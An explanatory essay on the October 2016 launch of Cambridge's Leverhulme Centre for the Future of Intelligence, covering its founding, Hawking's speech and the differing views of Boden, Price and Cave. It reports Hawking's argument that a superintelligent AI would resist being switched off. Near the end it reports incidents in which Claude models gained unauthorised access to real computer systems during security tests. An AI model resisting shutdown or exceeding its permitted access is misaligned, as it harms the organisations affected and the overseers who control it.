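# The Launch of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, October 2016

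## How the centre was founded and who its partners were

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people. It opened on the evening of Wednesday 19 October 2016 in the David Attenborough Building, on the University's New Museums Site, with a short speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking. Newspapers around the world reported his statement that powerful AI would turn out to be the best thing that had ever happened to people, or else the worst. The centre had taken nearly two years to set up, and its founders had planned for it to address much more than that question.

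### From a funding call to an opening

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research across the sciences and humanities, funded the centre. Its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) announced a new competition for research centres, each to receive up to £10 million over ten years. The Trust wanted "disruptive" thinking on a topic that mattered to present-day societies. It expected bids to mix disciplines, perhaps in combinations nobody had tried, and it was open to curiosity-driven work that was somewhat riskier than usual. Each UK university could lead only one bid, so Cambridge had to choose a single proposal. Other universities could join that bid as partners and still lead one of their own.

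Cambridge developed its proposal at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), an older centre at the University that works on threats to human survival. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to develop it, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *The future of intelligence*, a copy of the University's release on the award. The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), also at Cambridge, played a large part too. Huw Price, the philosopher who became CFI's director, said that a plan on this scale could not have been put together without CRASSH. Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, a notice from Price's college, described the roles of both centres as "pivotal".

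Cambridge announced the award on 3 December 2015. On the same day, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) described the next steps in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. The centre would first look for an executive director who could start in October 2016. About ten postdoctoral posts would follow at Cambridge and the partner universities, probably from April 2017. Ó hÉigeartaigh emphasised that ten years of funding meant able people could expect to make a lasting career in the field. The founders also hoped to raise longer-term funding.

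The search for a director took about half a year. The University of Cambridge's notice for the post, *Senior Research Associate*, required a doctorate in a relevant subject and enough technical background to deal credibly with AI researchers and computer scientists. Cambridge announced Stephen Cave's appointment in July 2016 in *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016). *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016), The Long and Short's report on the launch, described Cave as a writer, philosopher and former diplomat. His background was not in computer science, but it suited a centre based in the School of Arts and Humanities.

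Published sources give different dates for the centre's opening. Cambridge's release of December 2015 described the University as "launching" the centre, ten months before it opened. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* put the opening on a Monday in October 2016. The University of Cambridge (2016), in a notice published just before the event, gave the launch date as Wednesday 19 October, the day Hawking spoke.

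### The four universities and CSER

CFI was a partnership of four universities, with Cambridge in charge. Price was its academic director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning, was his deputy. The other three universities had "spokes", partner groups that would do part of the research under Cambridge's lead:

- At Oxford the head was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group on large questions about humanity's prospects.
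- At Imperial College London it was Murray Shanahan, a researcher in AI and robotics.
- At the University of California, Berkeley, it was Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers in the world.

CSER, which belonged to Cambridge, was heavily involved in planning CFI, and the two centres meant to work closely together. It is therefore easily mistaken for a fourth partner alongside the three spokes, and some accounts list it as one. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) explained that staff had developed the proposal at CSER and CRASSH but that CFI would stand alone. CFI also planned to collaborate with the Strategic AI Research Centre, a separate venture linking CSER with Oxford, which Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led together on a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The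 same few people were running several small organisations at once, so outsiders understandably mixed them up.

CSER studied many threats, including climate change, disease and war. Its work on AI focused mainly on catastrophe and on superintelligence, meaning machines much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. CFI was set up to study only AI, but more broadly than CSER did. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CFI would focus on the safe and beneficial development of AI over the long term, but would also study nearer problems such as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. On the eve of the launch, the University of Cambridge went further and presented CFI as the first centre of its kind to study both the risks and the benefits of AI, in both the short and the long term. "First of its kind" is publicity language, but the list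 of first projects shows that CFI's scope was broad.

### How unusual the grant was

CFI was one of four winners in the Leverhulme Trust's first competition for research centres, and each was awarded up to £10 million over ten years, according to the Trust's January 2016 newsletter (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). The other three were Sue Black's centre for forensic science at Dundee, Andrew Cooper's centre for the design of new materials at Liverpool, and David Beerling's centre for climate change mitigation at Sheffield. Cambridge called its £10 million "unprecedented" when it announced the award and again at the launch, but the fact that the other three centres had the same terms gives reason to doubt that description.

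There is still some case for the word, because the scheme was new and the sums were far above what the Trust usually gave to a single project. Its Research Leadership Awards, which allow a researcher to build a team, were worth at most £1 million. If all four centres received the full amount, they would have cost £40 million, more than a third of the roughly £110 million the Trust awarded in all of 2015.

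The grant was also large for research on the future of AI, though probably quite ordinary by the standards of the competition it came from. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited the entrepreneur Elon Musk with having "massively" boosted research on AI safety through a $10 million grants programme in January 2015. Cambridge's award came to about $15 million for one centre. Spread over ten years, this was about £1 million a year for work at four universities.

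### The first seven projects

CFI planned its first three years around seven projects. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, released on the night of the launch, gave that number but named only four of them. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre* listed six, taken from CFI's website. The two lists overlap and together include all seven. CFI's *Completed Projects*, an archive of old work, describes the aims of most of them, and advertisements for the first researchers provide much of the rest.

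- "Science, value and the future of intelligence" examined the value judgements that scientists bring to the study of intelligence. Such judgements can tie research to ideals like justice and equality, but they can also go unnoticed.
- "Policy and responsible innovation" asked how technologists, policymakers and others could work together on AI, and how a culture of safety might take hold inside the industry.
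- "The value alignment problem" looked for ways to give AI systems goals that accord with human values, so that a system with a lot of freedom to act does not do harm by accident.
- "Kinds of intelligence" tried to map the possible forms of intelligence, whether biological, artificial or a mixture. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Job* (2016), an advertisement from the week of the launch, named Marta Halina as its leader, with partners at Imperial. One aim was to predict more accurately how human-level AI might develop, that is, machines that can do the range of intellectual tasks that people can.
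- "Autonomous weapons – prospects for regulation" brought several disciplines to the question of how to regulate such weapons, whose military promise gives governments a strong reason to pay for more advanced AI.
- "AI: Agents and persons", which Price led, asked whether AI systems will always be tools or whether some will be persons with interests and rights. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Research Associate in the study of AI* there are two further questions: what very capable tools would do to people's sense of what a person is, and whether corporations and nations, which are also non-human agents, hold any lessons about machines.
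- "Trust and transparency" dealt with how to make algorithms open to inspection. CFI recruited for it jointly with Cambridge's engineers, as the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Postdoc position to study Trust and Transparency aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) records.

It is unclear exactly which projects belong on the list. The archive also contains projects on democratic politics and on forecasting breakthroughs in AI, and Cambridge mentioned democracy among the first topics before the launch. The general balance is still clear. The project on value alignment most directly addressed the old fear of a machine whose goals conflict with human ones. The work on weapons, policy and transparency concerned systems that already existed or that engineers could expect to build fairly soon, and two of the other projects were largely philosophical.

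Very little of this research had started when Hawking spoke. Cave told Business Insider that week that the core team had about 15 people and that CFI was starting to recruit postdoctoral researchers, about 12 in the first year. Some would work outside Cambridge, and some of those in Cambridge would stay in their existing offices. Applications for the post on kinds of intelligence closed a month after the launch. The post on agents and persons was advertised in January 2017, with a start date between April and October. The centre's international advisory board included the AI pioneer Margaret Boden and the astronomer Martin Rees.

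### The partnership by 2026

CFI and CSER began as separate centres with overlapping staff and now belong to the same institute. On 21 November 2023, Cambridge opened the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which joined them with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, a group that builds AI systems and studies how people use them. Cave became the institute's director, as the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* reported at the time. The institute is at 16 Mill Lane, on the street where CFI had expected in 2016 to get its own building.

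Cave is now co-director of the institute and academic director of CFI. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, has taken over as executive director, the institute announced in *Dr Rachel Adams*. Sonja Amadae directs CSER, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*. Price remains involved as founder and chair of CFI's strategy group. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the original bid from CSER, is an associate director of CFI. Henry Shevlin, another associate director, took a post as a philosopher at the AI company Google DeepMind from May 2026, Varsity reported in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

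The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* no longer lists Oxford as a partner. It names only two spokes, Imperial and Berkeley, and Russell still leads the Berkeley one. The University of Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after what the institute described as growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy. The closure probably explains Oxford's absence, although the Oxford spoke may have wound down earlier.

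CFI has also replaced the seven projects with broader programmes, on subjects such as AI and justice or the long-term safety of AI. Only one of the original titles, "Kinds of intelligence", is still used for a programme. CFI also teaches a part-time master's course in AI ethics and society and a newer MPhil, although teaching was not part of the announcements in 2015 and 2016.

It is less clear how the centre's work will be funded after the Leverhulme money. The tenth anniversary of its opening fell in October 2026. CFI still lists the Trust as its funder and names no other, while the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites the public to donate online. The Trust has continued the competition. The University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) sets out a new call for ten-year centres, and each university may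 still submit only one application.

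## What Hawking said and where the words came from

Hawking's speech at the opening was about 400 words long, and many of its sentences go back to a newspaper article he wrote with three other scientists in 2014. He kept revising them over the next two years, and the revisions changed the claim in his best-known sentence.

### The speech and its sources

Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, began by joking that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is mostly "the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change to find people studying the future of intelligence. He then credited human intelligence with everything civilisation has achieved, from mastering fire to understanding the cosmos. He believed there was "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory match and exceed human intelligence.

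He mentioned self-driving cars and a computer's victory at the board game Go as signs of progress. Investors were putting enormous sums into the field, and he expected the coming decades to make these achievements look small. He hoped that AI would amplify people's minds, help end disease and poverty, and perhaps undo some of industrialisation's damage to nature. He said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation.

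Hawking said that creating AI could also be the last event in the history of our civilisation, unless people learned to avoid the risks. He mentioned autonomous weapons, new ways for "the few to oppress the many", great disruption to the economy and, further off, an AI with a will that conflicts with ours. In the sentence that newspapers quoted, he said powerful AI "will be either the best, or the worst thing" in human history. He said nobody yet knew which, and that this was why he and a few others had called for more research in 2014. He was glad that "someone was listening". He called the centre's research crucial to the future of civilisation and of the species, and wished the researchers luck.

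The 2014 call was an article by Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. CSER announced it as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines", and *The Independent* ran a slightly different version as "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence". The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp's character becomes a superintelligent machine, was then in cinemas, and the four writers used it to argue that people should not dismiss such machines as science fiction.

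Hawking returned to the subject twice in 2015. In May he gave a talk at a Google conference outside London. Tegmark (2015) nicknamed the talk "A Brief History of Intelligence" in *Hawking AI speech*. In October Hawking answered questions from Reddit users. *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023) records that the site's moderators had gathered the questions in July and that Hawking chose which ones to answer. He worked on the replies in his own time, according to CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015), so they were more considered than live answers would have been.

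### The argument about brains and computers

The argument in the middle of the speech needs four steps, and Hawking left out the third:

1. A computer can achieve whatever a biological brain can achieve.
2. So a computer could match human intelligence.
3. Human intelligence is not the most that a computer could reach.
4. So a computer could exceed human intelligence.

Without the third step, machines might catch up with people and go no further. Hawking and his co-authors gave one version of this step in the 2014 article, where they wrote that no physical law rules out arrangements of particles that compute better than a human brain. The University of Cambridge gave a more practical reason in its launch release: machines do not have a brain's limited memory and slow biochemistry.

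The point about physics is hard to dispute, because evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking when the brain also had to fit inside a skull and run on food. But the point doesn't help engineers find a better arrangement. Cambridge's reason at least identifies where the advantage might come from. A machine that reasoned just like a person but a thousand times faster would outdo people at much of their work, though it might also make all their mistakes.

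At the launch, Hawking gave no argument for the first step, but he had given one in the Google talk. According to *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021), a transcript on a technology blog, he saw no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a computer. He also thought evolution implied that there could be none between an earthworm's brain and a human's. He concluded that computers could, in principle, do what human brains do.

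The part about evolution is the weaker half of Hawking's argument. Small steps connect worms to people, but they can add up to a large difference, such as the ability to do algebra. Hawking needed to show that evolution had never added anything a computer could not reproduce. Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who had worked with Hawking on black holes, thinks it did. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, Penrose (2019) argued that conscious understanding is essentially different from computation.

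Penrose's best-known argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of rules for deriving mathematical statements. If a formal system F is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". F cannot prove it, so it is true. A mathematician can apparently see that it is true, and Penrose concluded that no formal system, and hence no computer program, captures what the mathematician is doing.

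The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that F can itself prove that if F is consistent, the statement is true. To do better than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But a system that captured all of a person's reasoning might be as complicated as the whole brain, and there is no reason to expect anyone to see by inspection that it is consistent.

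Penrose had a second argument, which Chalmers took more seriously. It starts with a mathematician who knows that the system F captures her reasoning and that her reasoning is sound. She then knows that F is sound, and that it stays sound if she adds the fact "I am F" to it. So she can see that the Gödel statement of this enlarged system is true. This is a contradiction, because the enlarged system cannot prove that statement and she is now equivalent to the enlarged system. Penrose attributed the contradiction to the assumption that F captures her reasoning.

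Chalmers showed that a similar contradiction arises without that idea, as long as she can do arithmetic, can reason about her own beliefs and is certain of her own consistency. Suppose she considers the statement "I do not believe this statement". If she believed it, she would be inconsistent, and she is certain that she is not, so she concludes that she does not believe it. But that is what the statement asserts, so now she believes it. The contradiction comes from her certainty about her own soundness, and it would equally affect a mind that was nothing like a computer.

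Specialists largely side with Chalmers. In *On being 'dead-alive'*, a 1997 review in Times Higher Education, the physicist Brian Josephson reported that people who model the mind widely agreed that Penrose's use of Gödel was misconceived, although Josephson had some sympathy for Penrose's conclusion. The book he was reviewing included a commentary by Hawking, "Objections of an unashamed reductionist".

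Hawking was just as doubtful about the physics. Penrose looks for the non-computable ingredient in quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny protein tubes in the brain's cells. Hawking joked that Penrose seemed to think consciousness and quantum gravity must be related because both were mysteries. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017) also reports that Tegmark, Hawking's co-author in 2014, calculated that such effects would break down within about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to carry a thought. Penrose and his collaborator Stuart Hameroff reply by citing vibrations that Japanese scientists detected in microtubules in 2013.

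Hawking's first step is still a reasonable assumption, though no one has proved it. It also doesn't require machines to be conscious. Chalmers separates the question of what it takes to simulate a brain's activity from that of what it takes to produce conscious experience, and a machine without conscious experience could still outthink people. Penrose accepts that the brain obeys physical laws, so even if his objection is correct, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics, although it would not be a computer in the usual sense.

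### What "either the best or the worst" assumes

The sentence leaves out every outcome in between. AI might cure several diseases and put many people out of work, and historians might disagree about whether it was worth it. Some of the dangers in the speech are also less extreme. Economic disruption is bad, but few people would consider it worse than past disasters such as the Black Death.

To rule out any outcome between the best and the worst, Hawking had to assume that powerful AI will have enormous effects and that nearly all of them will be good or nearly all bad. He had given reasons for both assumptions before, but he left them out of the speech. To support the first, the 2014 article cited the mathematician Irving Good, who realised in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. Hawking wrote in his Reddit answers, reprinted in Tegmark's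 *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015), that this process might produce machines further above us in intelligence than we are above snails.

According to the 2014 article, the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. But the outcome could be terrible even with the control problem solved, because a small group could have perfect control of a superintelligence and use it to oppress everybody else, a danger Hawking raised in his own speech. So even if control is all or nothing, the future does not simply divide into a very good outcome with control and a very bad one without it.

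People might also control the machines well enough but share the gains badly. When a Reddit user asked Hawking about unemployment caused by automation, he replied that the outcome would depend on how the wealth was distributed. Everyone could live in luxurious leisure, or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners of the machines successfully lobbied against redistribution. He thought the trend was towards the second. Here too he described only two extremes, though most economies have always been somewhere between them.

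As a forecast, then, the sentence claims too much. Hawking could have justified a research centre by saying only that both extremes are possible and that research could change the odds, which is roughly what he and his co-authors had written in 2014.

### How the wording changed

| Text | "Best or worst" | Signs of progress | What AI might help to end | Creating AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 article | "potentially the best or worst thing" | Self-driving cars, *Jeopardy!*, digital assistants | War, disease, poverty | "would be the biggest event" |
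| May 2015 talk | "would be either the best or the worst thing" | Self-driving cars, *Jeopardy!*, digital assistants | War, disease, poverty | "would be the biggest event" |
| October 2015 answers | "likely to be either the best or worst thing" | – | – | – |
| October 2016 speech | "will be either the best, or the worst thing" | Self-driving cars, Go | Disease, poverty | "could be the biggest event" |

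Hawking's wording went from "potentially" in the article to "likely to be" in the Reddit answers and "will be" in the speech, but he had already dropped "potentially" in the Google talk, five months before he wrote "likely", so he did not grow steadily more certain. He may have been more careful on Reddit because of the question. A recent graduate in AI had asked whether he meant current systems or something far off. He said he meant the distant kind, and warned against trusting anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in the questioner's lifetime. In the Google talk, though, he had guessed that computers would probably overtake people within 100 years, a remark that CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015) put in its headline.

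The subject of the sentence also changed, which probably matters more than the change of verb. In the Google talk Hawking spoke of "super intelligent AI", and on Reddit of human-level AI and beyond. At the launch he said "powerful AI", which could include much more modest machines. It is easier to believe that a superintelligence would leave no middle ground than that any powerful AI would. "Would be" also makes the claim conditional on somebody building the AI, while "will be" assumes that somebody will.

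Hawking's other large claim became weaker. In 2014 he said success in creating AI "would" be the biggest event in human history, but in 2016 he said it "could" be the biggest in the history of our civilisation, which is a shorter period. So he did not strengthen every claim, and the changes may owe as much to the editing of a short speech as to any change of mind. He was gloomier in December 2014, when he told the BBC, without offering a best case, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* reported.

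Some of the other changes brought the text up to date. IBM's Watson had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, before the launch. Hawking did not explain why he no longer included the end of war among his hopes. That hope had always fitted poorly with his warning about autonomous weapons, which he kept. He added the hope of repairing the natural world and the worry about the few oppressing the many. In the Google talk he had said that automation might bring "great prosperity and equality", but by October 2015 he was writing about technology "driving ever-increasing inequality".

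### An AI with "a will of its own"

The most striking addition in 2016 was the idea of an AI that develops a will of its own, which seems to contradict what Hawking had told Reddit a year earlier. A teacher of AI had complained there about "The Terminator Conversation" with students who worry about evil machines. The teacher thought the real danger was software that relentlessly optimises a function its designers wrote. Hawking largely agreed, writing, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could harm people without hating them, just as people building a hydroelectric dam might flood an ants' nest without hating the ants.

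The two statements are compatible if "will" means only that the system has goals and pursues them against resistance. Hawking had also explained on Reddit how that could happen. Drawing on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he wrote that a very intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, whatever goal its designers gave it, because both would help it achieve that goal. Such an AI would resist being switched off, and so would appear to have a will of its own, without feeling any anger towards the person trying to switch it off.

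Still, the phrase was a poor choice for a general audience. "Of its own" suggests a machine that abandons its instructions and develops other goals, whereas the danger Hawking described on Reddit can come from a machine that follows badly chosen instructions too well. He had also agreed there with a biologist who warned against assuming that AI would have the goals of an evolved animal. He or his editors evidently saw no conflict, since both phrases appear in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his last book, published in 2018 after his death.

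### Who had been listening

Hawking's thanks to whoever "was listening" referred to a complaint in the 2014 article. The article said that if aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, we would not just reply that we would leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. It added that little serious research was going on outside a few non-profit institutes, and named four, including CSER and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

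Both institutes contributed to CFI, since its proposal came largely out of CSER and Bostrom led the Oxford spoke. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, who co-wrote the article, also had ties to the project. Moss (2014), in a Cambridge notice about the article, listed all three as members of CSER's advisory board, and Russell went on to lead the Berkeley spoke. In its *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018), CSER thanked Hawking for helping to establish it between 2011 and 2015 and for staying on its scientific advisory board.

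So the people who had asked for more research were largely the same people who would now do it. The Leverhulme Trust, an outsider, responded by funding the work. It may not have been responding to Hawking in particular, since its competition was open to bids on any suitable subject and the call mentioned neither AI nor the article.

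## How the other speakers and the directors saw AI

The people who would run and advise CFI did not all share Hawking's view of AI. Margaret Boden, an AI pioneer on its advisory board, spoke at the same event and doubted that the field was moving as fast as he thought. Huw Price, the academic director, agreed with Hawking about how large AI's effects would be but thought that making it safe was only part of the job. Stephen Cave, the executive director, worried more about what people would become once they relied on machines.

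### Who spoke at the launch

Published accounts identify three speakers: Hawking, Boden, and Zoubin Ghahramani, the deputy director, who introduced Hawking. The only source for the introduction is the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016), a notice from a week later. The University of Cambridge (2016) mentioned only Hawking and Boden on its philosophy faculty's site.

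Price and Cave may have spoken too, but their known remarks are statements to the press. Price's best-known sentence was already in the notice the University of Cambridge (2016) issued the day before the launch. Cave's remarks appeared in AFP's *British artificial intelligence hub opens*, which was written before Hawking spoke. The same report included most of Boden's official statement, so her most widely quoted words probably came from a prepared text as well. The University of Cambridge printed Hawking's speech in full but only five sentences from Boden.

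### Boden on machines that cannot care

Boden, a professor of cognitive science at the University of Sussex, had worked on AI for more than 50 years. She was mainly interested in using ideas from computing to understand the mind. In 1977 she published *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, which explained in detail, without any code, what existing programs could and couldn't do. She had been writing about the limitations of AI for decades when she said in her launch statement that they "present grave dangers given uncritical use". She was also enthusiastic about AI. She thought it could help with social problems and had already advanced the sciences of mind and life.

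Boden worried that people would give machines work that machines could not really do. She told the reporter for the BBC's *Stephen Hawking* that she was not worried about imminent extinction, but that she was scared by the enthusiasm, especially in Japan, for using robots to look after old and sick people, which she thought might be dehumanising. A year later she gave an example from childcare, reported in *AI hype prompts awareness of human side* (O'Connell, 2017). A child is watching *Bambi* with a robot nanny when Bambi's mother is shot. The robot might tell the distraught child that it is only a story, but it would not understand what it was saying. Programmers could prepare it for this film if they knew the child would watch it, but Boden called that cheating.

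She developed the argument in June 2018, in the first of the annual lectures that CFI named after her. According to the abstract (Boden 2018, *Public Lecture by Professor Margaret Boden*), people adopt goals because they have needs, and those needs are the basis of caring about anything. Computers have no needs, so they have no real goals and cannot care. Boden concluded that people cannot truly collaborate with AI systems, so working alongside them will not provide the wellbeing that ordinary employment does. She also concluded that AI is mostly unsuitable wherever a relationship between two people is crucial, though cultures differ about which situations those are.

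The argument is strong because it does not depend on how clever the machine is. A better program might say the right thing to the child and still not care whether the child stopped crying. The weak point is the claim that computers cannot have needs. *Meh bots* (2018), a reply on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, accepted that no existing computer had anything like human motivation, but was not convinced by her account of why computers could never have it.

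Boden also used the argument to dismiss a robot takeover, where it is less convincing. She told the British Academy Review in 2018 that robots would not take over because they would not be intelligent enough and would not want to. She added that in solving the problems people give them, they might find solutions "which don't suit us". That concession largely undermines her second reason. The danger Hawking had described on Reddit came from a very competent machine with the wrong goals. It required no desire in Boden's sense, and a machine unable to care about anything would also be indifferent to people's safety.

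### Price on an event that happens once

Price called the creation of machine intelligence "a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event" and said that CFI aimed to build a broad community to make the future as good as possible. Nine days later, he explained why in *We need the best of human intelligence* (Price, 2016). He argued that people will share the planet with a great deal of non-biological intelligence and have to get the change right first time. Nobody would go through it again unless a calamity destroyed technological civilisation but left survivors. He thought the task was too large for any one company or country.

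Price also thought research on safety and short-term effects such as job losses would not be enough. He borrowed a comparison from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had co-founded CSER. If humanity were setting off into space in a fleet of giant ships, people would want to know that the ships were safe and that everyone had food, but they would also want to know where the fleet was going. Price thought people knew of some futures to avoid but had hardly begun to compare the rest.

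This is a good reason to have philosophers at such a centre, but a change that happens only once doesn't have to be got right the first time. Industrialisation also happened only once, and countries spent well over a century correcting its mistakes with factory laws, sewers and clean air acts. Price's urgency is justified if machines could overtake people quickly, or if early choices about them would be hard to reverse. If the change is slow and people stay in control, there will be many chances to get it right.

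### Cave on trust and dependence

Cave told AFP that people need not see AI as replacing them, because it could enhance them by helping them make better decisions based on better evidence. But he said people need to be very sure that AI systems are trustworthy before delegating important decisions to them (Guihaire, 2016, *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*). He also wanted to ensure that the systems' goals fitted human values. Cave's condition covers both Boden's worry and Hawking's, because a system can be untrustworthy if it performs poorly or if it competently pursues the wrong goal.

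In an interview the following March (Armstrong 2017, in *AI*), Cave said he worried less about robots with machine guns than about people losing their skills. A family doctor who already consults a computer might end up just typing in symptoms and reading out the answer. The health service might then as well do without the doctor, but Cave asked who would know about medicine if it did. He also imagined a prosperous society in which people had no meaningful work and escaped into virtual reality.

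Cave thought a public backlash was as big a risk as the technology itself. He compared it to the reaction against genetically modified food and suggested that a populist American government might ban driverless cars if large numbers of truck drivers lost their jobs. People would then lose what he considered enormous benefits. He repeated Hawking's hope that this technological revolution might repair some of the damage done by the last one, though he called it "not terribly realistic". His example was a shared fleet of driverless cars that would replace 95 per cent of all cars and free space in cities for greenery.

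He also disliked "human-level" as a goal for AI. Pocket calculators never did arithmetic the way people do, and he expected AI systems to be brilliant at some things and hopeless at others, in a mix unlike any person's. He suspected that Westerners feared clever machines partly because Western thinkers had long used intelligence to justify who should rule.

### How fast AI would advance

Boden agreed with Hawking that human-level AI was possible in principle, according to *Professor Margaret Boden's talk*, Chace's account of a lecture she gave at CSER in 2015. They differed about how hard it would be. In the abstract of *Human-level AI*, Boden identified relevance as a key obstacle. A person can usually tell which of the countless things they know bear on a problem, and programs could not. She also mentioned computer vision. By 2017 she was sceptical that human-level AI would arrive this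 century and called predictions of 2030 "nonsense".

Ghahramani's view was closer to Hawking's. When Cambridge announced the grant in 2015, he said that machine learning was advancing at "a tremendous pace" and that machines had near-human abilities at many tasks, including translation and driving.

The evidence since then favours Hawking and Ghahramani. In a 2018 interview, Boden said that no machine would ever converse in a rich and subtle way with an educated person about matters of human interest (Bealing, *It is "sheer fantasy"*, 2018). People now have such conversations with chatbots every day. Boden, who died in 2025, might have replied that chatbots do not understand what they write, but her prediction was about what machines would be able to do.

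Mathematics provides harder evidence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

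According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Boden thought programs would struggle to find the relevant parts of so much material. Alpöge guided Claude for months, but Torres also mentions several hundred results that OpenAI released in October, most of which its AI produced from a single prompt. Hawking said in his speech that the victory at Go would come to look small, and only ten years later it does beside these results.

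Boden could still be right about part of this. A computer can check answers in mathematics, so a system can fail thousands of times and keep only what works, but nobody has a program that checks whether a frightened child has been properly comforted. A fair test of her forecast would be whether one system could learn almost any desk job about as quickly as a new employee, including jobs where good judgement is hard to assess. If a system passes before 2030, she was wrong about the date she dismissed most firmly.

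### Capable machines or misplaced trust

The danger Hawking saw in capable machines whose goals conflict with ours should grow as AI improves, while the danger Boden saw in AI's limitations should shrink as engineers remove them. But misplaced trust could become more dangerous even as machines make fewer mistakes. People would have less reason to check a more accurate version of the diagnostic tool in Cave's doctor example, and fewer of them would be able to. Boden had a similar worry about young professionals who train with AI and then meet a problem it cannot solve.

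Recent incidents support both accounts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The company had already explained three of them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it blamed its own operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

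The second part is close to what Hawking feared. The models did not need malice to break in, and a less capable system could not have done it. The first part fits Boden's warning about uncritical use, because the testers told the models they had no internet access when they did. Better-run tests would have prevented these break-ins, but would not have changed how the models behaved once they had the chance.

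Investigators could help settle the matter by recording serious incidents over several generations of models and asking whether a more competent system would have avoided each one. The findings would favour Boden if the answer was mostly yes, and Hawking if it was mostly no and the harm increased as models improved.

### Present harms and distant ones

Boden wanted people to deal first with harms that were already appearing. In 2015 she listed unemployment, computer companions and autonomous robots, some of them military. Price wanted serious work on the long term as well, and still held that view after leaving CFI. Price (2023) criticised newspaper articles that dismissed the risk of human extinction from AI, including one that called it purely hypothetical.

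Their views were closer than this suggests. Boden thought that the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, was an illusion, but she also said that worrying about it had done some good by alerting AI researchers to the dangers she considered real. The division between present and future harms has also become harder to defend. In 2016 a machine that did harm while pursuing its task too narrowly was mainly a worry about the future, and by 2026 Anthropic was investigating examples. On that point the evidence supports Price and Hawking, who wanted people to start early. How to divide money between present and future harms is partly a moral question, but it would be easier to answer if researchers could show that safeguards built for today's models also work on much stronger ones.

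Boden's argument about near-term harms has held up best on the care of old people. Fluent conversation is not evidence that a machine cares, and some scientists doubt that computing could ever produce a mind to which things matter. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won an essay prize in 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of living things than of computation. If he is right, a robot carer could become as skilled as any nurse and still feel nothing for the patient. Seth's argument is philosophical, though, and does not show that robot carers make old people worse off.

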